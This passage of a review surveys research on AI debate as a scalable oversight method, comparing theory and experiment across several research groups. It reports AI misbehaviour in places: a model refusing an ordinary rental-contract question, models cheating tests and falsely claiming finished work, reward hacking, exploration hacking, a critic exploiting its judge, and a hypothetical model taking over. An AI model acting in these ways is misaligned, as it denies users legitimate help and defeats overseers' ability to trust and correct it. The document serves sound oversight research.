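They recommend that developers explore cooperative training and be cautious about unreliable judges. Canadian public funders and the Vector Institute supported much of the work. Co-author Vinayak Pathak has funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation.

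Li and colleagues, at UT Austin, UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, prioritize the model of human judgment. Because of their lower bound, they want theorists to use more information about how people judge or to exploit a dishonest debater's limits. A Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson funds one lead author, and a US National Science Foundation institute funds the other.

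Their results could change the priority of several problems on UK AISI's list. Their protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate with a much simpler Bob, so AISI's question about reducing the original Bob's computing power now matters less. But they also propose learning more about human judgment than people's answers reveal, which conflicts with AISI's rule that useful results must hold for any oracle.

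Chen and colleagues at MIT also want to assume more about the judge, but their first suggestion for future work is to find out which real oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocol. They also ask how to verify tasks that people cannot describe precisely. This may be the hardest problem on any of the lists, because the theorems about debate also need an agreed way to combine answers.

Carro and colleagues, most of them at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe, study the judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they ran experiments with people and collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly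 improve accuracy.

Deliberation could also make judgments worse. On panels of similar judges, minorities that started out right gave up their answer more often than minorities that started out wrong corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but that fully automated training is risky. Their results raise a concern about Buhl and colleagues' safety case, in which a trained model replaces the human judge for much of the training.

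### Resolution

The biggest organisational change came in 2026, when Irving and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the founding to June. The founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that approaches alignment through singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. Irving and another founder, Jacob Pfau, wrote the debate safety case with two others.

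Irving now leads Resolution, and its research directors will report to him. The launch post also listed him as chief scientist at UK AISI. Several other members of UK AISI's alignment team are joining him, so it is unclear how much work on debate will continue at the institute.

In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, several times the size of the entire Alignment Project. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. However, $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $108 million includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch.

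Resolution lists debate under scalable oversight, one of its five research areas. The other four are learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of AI personas. The first research divisions will cover only some of these areas, depending on which directors join, so debate does not yet have a guaranteed team.

Where Resolution does discuss debate, it stresses training. Its founders write that even if debate's equilibria are safe, debate is useless if practical training cannot reach them. They hope that learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training can reach. Lechner and colleagues have a similar concern, but they study idealized learners, while Resolution wants to study how real neural networks learn.

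Resolution also organises research differently from the May 2025 agenda. UK AISI wanted to divide alignment into separate problems for specialists around the world. Resolution's founders expect the most useful results to come from combining fields, and worry that separate organisations that share ideas every six months will be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. They therefore want researchers from different fields to work closely together and automate much of the research with AI. They do not think any single approach is highly likely to succeed, and say that if they find only obstacles, they will publicise them.

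### Shared priorities and neglected problems

The table compares the groups' agendas and theoretical papers. "Open" means a group lists the problem as a question or aim, and "result" means the group has published a theorem about it. A dash means the documents contain neither, though the group may be working on the problem elsewhere.

| Problem | UK AISI | Google DeepMind theorists and co-authors | MIT | Vector Institute and co-authors | Resolution |
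|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing power | Open, result | Open, result | Result, for one AI system | – | – |
| Unstable arguments | Open, result | Open, result | Open, result | – | – |
| Errors by human judges | Open | – | – | Result | – |
| Learning more about the judge than its answers | – | Open | Open, result | – | – |
| Words that change meaning | Only through cross-examination | – | – | – | – |
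| Training that reaches the intended play | Open | – | – | Open, result | Open |
| Exploration hacking | Open | – | – | – | – |
| Tests with people or current models | Open | Open | Open | – | Open |

Stability and practical tests have the broadest support. Three groups have proved theorems that depend on stability, and UK AISI and MIT both ask how often real tasks have it, but none of the groups has measured it for a real argument. Human error also has support beyond this table, since Anthropic's published research directions include overseeing AI systems when human judgments contain systematic errors.

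The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of groups suggests, because they share people and funders. Irving helped write UK AISI's agenda, worked on several of the papers with Google DeepMind and now leads Resolution. Brown-Cohen is an author of every Google DeepMind theory paper in the comparison. Coefficient Giving funds Resolution and supports researchers in Austin and Canada, while UK AISI funds the MIT group. The groups may agree because these problems matter most, but they could also agree because they started with a shared view of what matters.

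The groups disagree most sharply about what makes AI systems hard to supervise. Most of the theorists attribute the difficulty to computing power, whereas Lechner and colleagues attribute it to what AI systems have learned. If Lechner and colleagues are right, faster protocols will help less than a better understanding of training. Chen and colleagues also doubt that developers can count on having two suitable debaters, which the other groups mostly assume.

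Shifting definitions receive the least attention. No group lists them as a separate problem, although UK AISI asks how to bring cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate, which might help. One reason may be that the problem is hard to pose to complexity theorists, whose models usually begin with statements that are already either true or false. None of the groups has measured how accurately people answer the leaf questions that trained debaters choose, although AISI does ask how to design human input.

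There is also little work on how the problems interact. Li and colleagues limit how much computing an honest Alice needs but assume that the judge is always right. Lechner and colleagues allow the judge to make mistakes but don't limit the debaters' computing. Irving's protocol for systematic error has no proof for debaters with limited computing power. A real system would face all these difficulties at once, and none of the groups has a theorem for that case.

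## Whether theory or experiment should lead

A theorem covering all these difficulties could take years to find. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working toward such results or to train debaters now and see which difficulties matter. Nearly all of them want both, so they mostly disagree about which should guide the other.

### The case for theory

Irving made a detailed case for theory in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system yet, so researchers need a substitute. They can study the strongest current models, run a small experiment that imitates an expected problem, or write a mathematical model of a system with superhuman heuristics. AI companies mostly study current models, and Irving worries that this will miss failures that begin only when systems pass human ability.

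Irving gives debate as one example. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but he says current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. Theorists can analyze debates of any length, but experiments with these models cannot show what happens in long ones, where theory predicts both the largest gains and the worst obfuscated arguments.

Irving also doubts that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. Around 2022, he worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, which the team had trained to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems.

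Developers can fix such mistakes if they notice them in time. During the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself but then lost badly to a person, so the developers changed the training. Irving argues that alignment may not allow this kind of correction. He imagines a superintelligent model with a 20% chance of turning out weak and a 20% chance of taking over the world. A developer could replace a weak model with a better one. But if each new model had an independent 20% chance of taking over, the risk across three models would be about 49%, and nobody could undo a takeover.

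In its launch post, Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof can also help experimenters decide what to measure. Li and colleagues' theorem, for example, gives researchers a specific reason to estimate ρ for real arguments and to find out how often people accept false leaf claims. Resolution wants to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove guarantees about neural networks themselves. It concedes that its theories will be "toy" ones, and that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

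### The case for experiment

Beth Barnes, who ran the human experiments that uncovered obfuscated arguments, praised Brown-Cohen and Irving's technical work in a 2025 comment under their post. But she was "a bit less excited about pure theory work" than about making debate work in practice, though she thought a mixture of theory and experiment could help.

The proofs idealize both the judge and the debaters, so a real system could break a theorem's conditions and still work well, or meet most of them and fail because of something the theorem leaves out. In her comment, Barnes suggests that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because debaters cannot build them for most claims or because an honest debater usually has a short, stable argument available. She also finds it plausible that her own recipe for building them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what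 debaters know. If obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, some of the most difficult theoretical work on debate would be unnecessary, and researchers would find this out by studying actual debates.

In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau raises the question of how many resources debate requires. Based on experience with current models, he expects language models to keep generalizing usefully from tasks with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check. In that case, debate is worth using only if it makes this generalization more reliable without requiring too many resources. Developers can't work out that requirement from a theorem about what happens with enough training.

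More broadly, AI companies favor experiment because it has worked for decades in machine learning. Irving, who disagrees with them, recalls sketching the argument on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He says Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to generalize to good behaviour as it grew. The interviewer, Tom Reed, adds that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones should generalize better. Irving replies that a recent model refused to answer a question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This shows that recent models still misjudge ordinary requests, but not that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. His stronger reply is that companies have tried hard to eliminate reward hacking and their released models still do it.

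Models also change faster than theory develops. Prover-estimator debate appeared two years after doubly-efficient debate, and correcting its theorem took another year. But experimental results also go out of date quickly. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which is weak evidence about the debaters of 2026. The 2018 theorem still holds, although its assumptions may be no more realistic now than they were then.

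### What the history of debate supports

Researchers first found obfuscated arguments, the most important known flaw in debate, through experiments in which people debated, even though Irving says it is easy to write down a theoretical model of the flaw. The flaw did not show up in the 2018 theorem because the theorem assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

However, people played the debaters in those experiments, not AI models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends this method because some human problems may appear only in realistic discussions, which the AI systems of 2019 could not manage. The discovery therefore supports experiments that imitate strong debaters more than tests of whatever models are available.

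Theorists have only partly fixed the flaw. Newer protocols can stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but Barnes notes that prover-estimator debate does not solve her original examples. Irving, who helped design that protocol, said in the 2026 interview that "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Other theorists also found a mistake in the protocol's main theorem that an experiment with real debaters would have been unlikely to reveal.

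Most later experiments tested whether debate makes judges more accurate than some simpler method. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five such papers from 2023 and 2024 and discusses how to compare protocols that are each claimed to have a theoretical advantage. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving described the experiments that followed hers as "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought this had led to too little experimental work on the details.

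A rough calculation supports him. Suppose judges are right in 84% of debates, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and dishonest debaters then learn to obfuscate successfully in a random 5% of debates. Accuracy would fall to about 80%. Researchers would need about 1,300 debates from before the debaters learned to obfuscate and 1,300 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, while Michael and colleagues had 154 debates in total.

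Barnes proposes testing whether well-trained judges who study each debate closely almost always reach the right answer, rather than whether they beat a baseline. Failures then show up quickly. If a protocol is supposed to be right 99% of the time but is really right 84% of the time, 30 debates will produce at least three wrong verdicts about 88% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for a protocol that meets the standard. Success takes longer to establish, since 95% confidence that a protocol is right at least 99% of the time requires 299 debates without a mistake.

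Irving agreed with her about the high standard, and he said UK AISI hoped to support more experiments with people and build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. His criticism is therefore a reason to run better experiments and does not by itself favor theory. But more data of the same kind would not be enough. Michael and colleagues' debates lasted fewer than three rounds on average, and their debaters could look up the answer in a story, so even thousands of such debates might never produce an argument whose flaw neither side could find.

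Lechner and colleagues object that debate theory has neglected learning, and they address this with more theory rather than experiments. They show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in learning, which would be hard to discover by training a handful of models. But anyone who trains a debater has to deal with learning immediately, as Google DeepMind did when its critic learned to exploit the judge.

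Some results fit both views. Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An experimenter could conclude that long debates are not worth running, while Irving could reply that current models cannot yet sustain them. That reply may be right, but it could excuse any disappointing result. Theorists can avoid this by stating in advance which results would count against their claims. Li and colleagues' theorem makes this possible because it sets a minimum rate at which debates should catch wrong answers.

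### Different evidence for different claims

UK AISI's safety case method is meant to combine theory and experiment without either one leading. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) places it between pure testing, which cannot cover every case in advance, and full verification, which would prove that a model follows a specification on every input. Full verification seems too hard, so the method uses theory to prove that a training game is safe at equilibrium and experiments to show that training has reached an equilibrium.

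UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually favourable to alignment methods, so a method that works on them could still fail elsewhere. It suggests first making a theoretical argument that a method should still work on harder tasks, then using experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Researchers may be able to test an assumption on ordinary questions even when they cannot check the conclusion. Alternatively, one team could train harmful goals into a model without revealing how. A second team would then apply the alignment method, and researchers would measure how much of the harmful behaviour remains.

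A safety case also shows where evidence is missing. In their diagram, Buhl and colleagues leave blank the box for evidence that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium. They suggest adding separate arguments based on the system's behaviour or internal workings, so that the case could still hold if one argument is flawed.

Someone still has to check whether the experimental results satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier prover-estimator debate example, guaranteeing that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong required each debater to be within about 0.00004 of its best reply. Suppose an experiment shows that neither debater can improve by more than 0.01. The theorem and the measurement may both be correct, but together they guarantee nothing, because the measured bound is 250 times too large.

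Most mismatches would be harder to see. Brown-Cohen and Irving think their protocol may be too restrictive to train with exactly as written, so they list the main features an experiment should preserve. A successful experiment might then support a looser protocol than the one in the theorem, and researchers would have to judge whether the proof still applies.

Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they lack clear criteria and people make systematic mistakes on them. One of their examples is judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the safety of a new agent. Physicists have often recovered from poor judgments by testing their hypotheses and trying again, but trial and error works less well in fields such as psychology, where firm tests are difficult. In alignment, the decisive test might be deploying a dangerous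 system.

If each of Buhl and colleagues' four main claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, depending on how the claims are correlated. This range doesn't account for the possibility that all four are true but still fail to establish safety.

### If debate itself fails

Work on debate could still be useful even if debate turned out not to work. The commenter Charlie welcomed UK AISI's list of problems although he did not expect debate to "pan out". He noted that researchers could equally start by asking how to make learning from human feedback work, or model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a learned model of its environment.

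Charlie divided UK AISI's problems into theorems about particular debate ideas and attempts to make vague notions precise. He considered the theorems the most specific to debate. He thought a third kind of work was missing. Some notions, such as systematic human error, may be too broad for researchers to define before applying them. Researchers might need to develop these notions gradually or extract them from other trained systems.

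The respondent, apparently Irving, considered the division reasonable and agreed that some of the ideas should be independent of debate. He also thought learning theory might describe the errors that remain after training. On human error, he cited the limit on the share of wrong answers that Irving published soon afterward. Using this limit avoids having to define every kind of error.

The exchange gives researchers a reason to begin with theoretical and experimental problems that matter under several approaches. For instance, measurements of how people judge isolated claims would be useful for any method that breaks a task into parts. However, a solution might not transfer completely. A guarantee that a model has explored every rewarding strategy helps only if the reward is trustworthy, and debate was supposed to provide that reward.

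### Working against a deadline

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Irving thinks superintelligence could well arrive in two to three years, though he says it could take ten.

Supporters of theory think a short deadline makes it more urgent to understand a method before developers depend on it. A short deadline also limits which theories are worth pursuing. Irving says theories that take decades to build would come too late, so he hopes the missing ideas are mathematically shallow. He thinks a good definition of a system that combines speed with learned heuristics might lead to progress in six months or a year. Proofs that a method cannot work would also be valuable, because they could justify a pause or a safer algorithm that costs several times as much to run. He believes AI development should already be slowing down.

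Supporters of experiment think the deadline favors methods that developers can already run, since they can learn more about future systems from each new model. Experiments with people are slower, but they need not take years. Researchers could probably finish the study of leaf questions outlined earlier well before March 2028. The safety case approach lets specialists work on many problems at once, but it leaves the difficult job of combining their results until near the end.

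### Whether AI systems could do the theory

Irving proposes automating theory to deal with the shortage of time. He thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiment because a computer can check formal proofs, which provides a clear reward for training AI systems to write them. Resolution points to recent progress by frontier models in mathematics, including the refutation of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

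But Resolution also suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In the correction to prover-estimator debate, for example, a proof checker could have rejected an invalid step, but it could not have shown that the new definition of stability describes arguments in law or science.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes in this kind of judgment, even if they are not trying to sabotage the research. They cite convincing but false mathematical proofs by AI models and two results from models available in the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A proof checker would catch a false formal proof, but no equivalent program can detect that a true theorem is irrelevant.

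Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can do this work by giving them research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate would make a good test. Researchers could give it to a model whose training data doesn't include the 2026 revision and check whether the model finds the mistake and proposes a useful replacement for the faulty definition.

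Resolution plans for people and AI systems to work together, using proofs and experiments as separate filters for bad ideas, but it is not confident that automation will succeed in time. Buhl and colleagues argue that progress on debate would be useful even if AI systems did most of the alignment research, because a better understanding of alignment would help people evaluate the systems' proposals. If people used debate to check a proposed theory of debate, they would be relying on the method whose reliability the theory was meant to establish.
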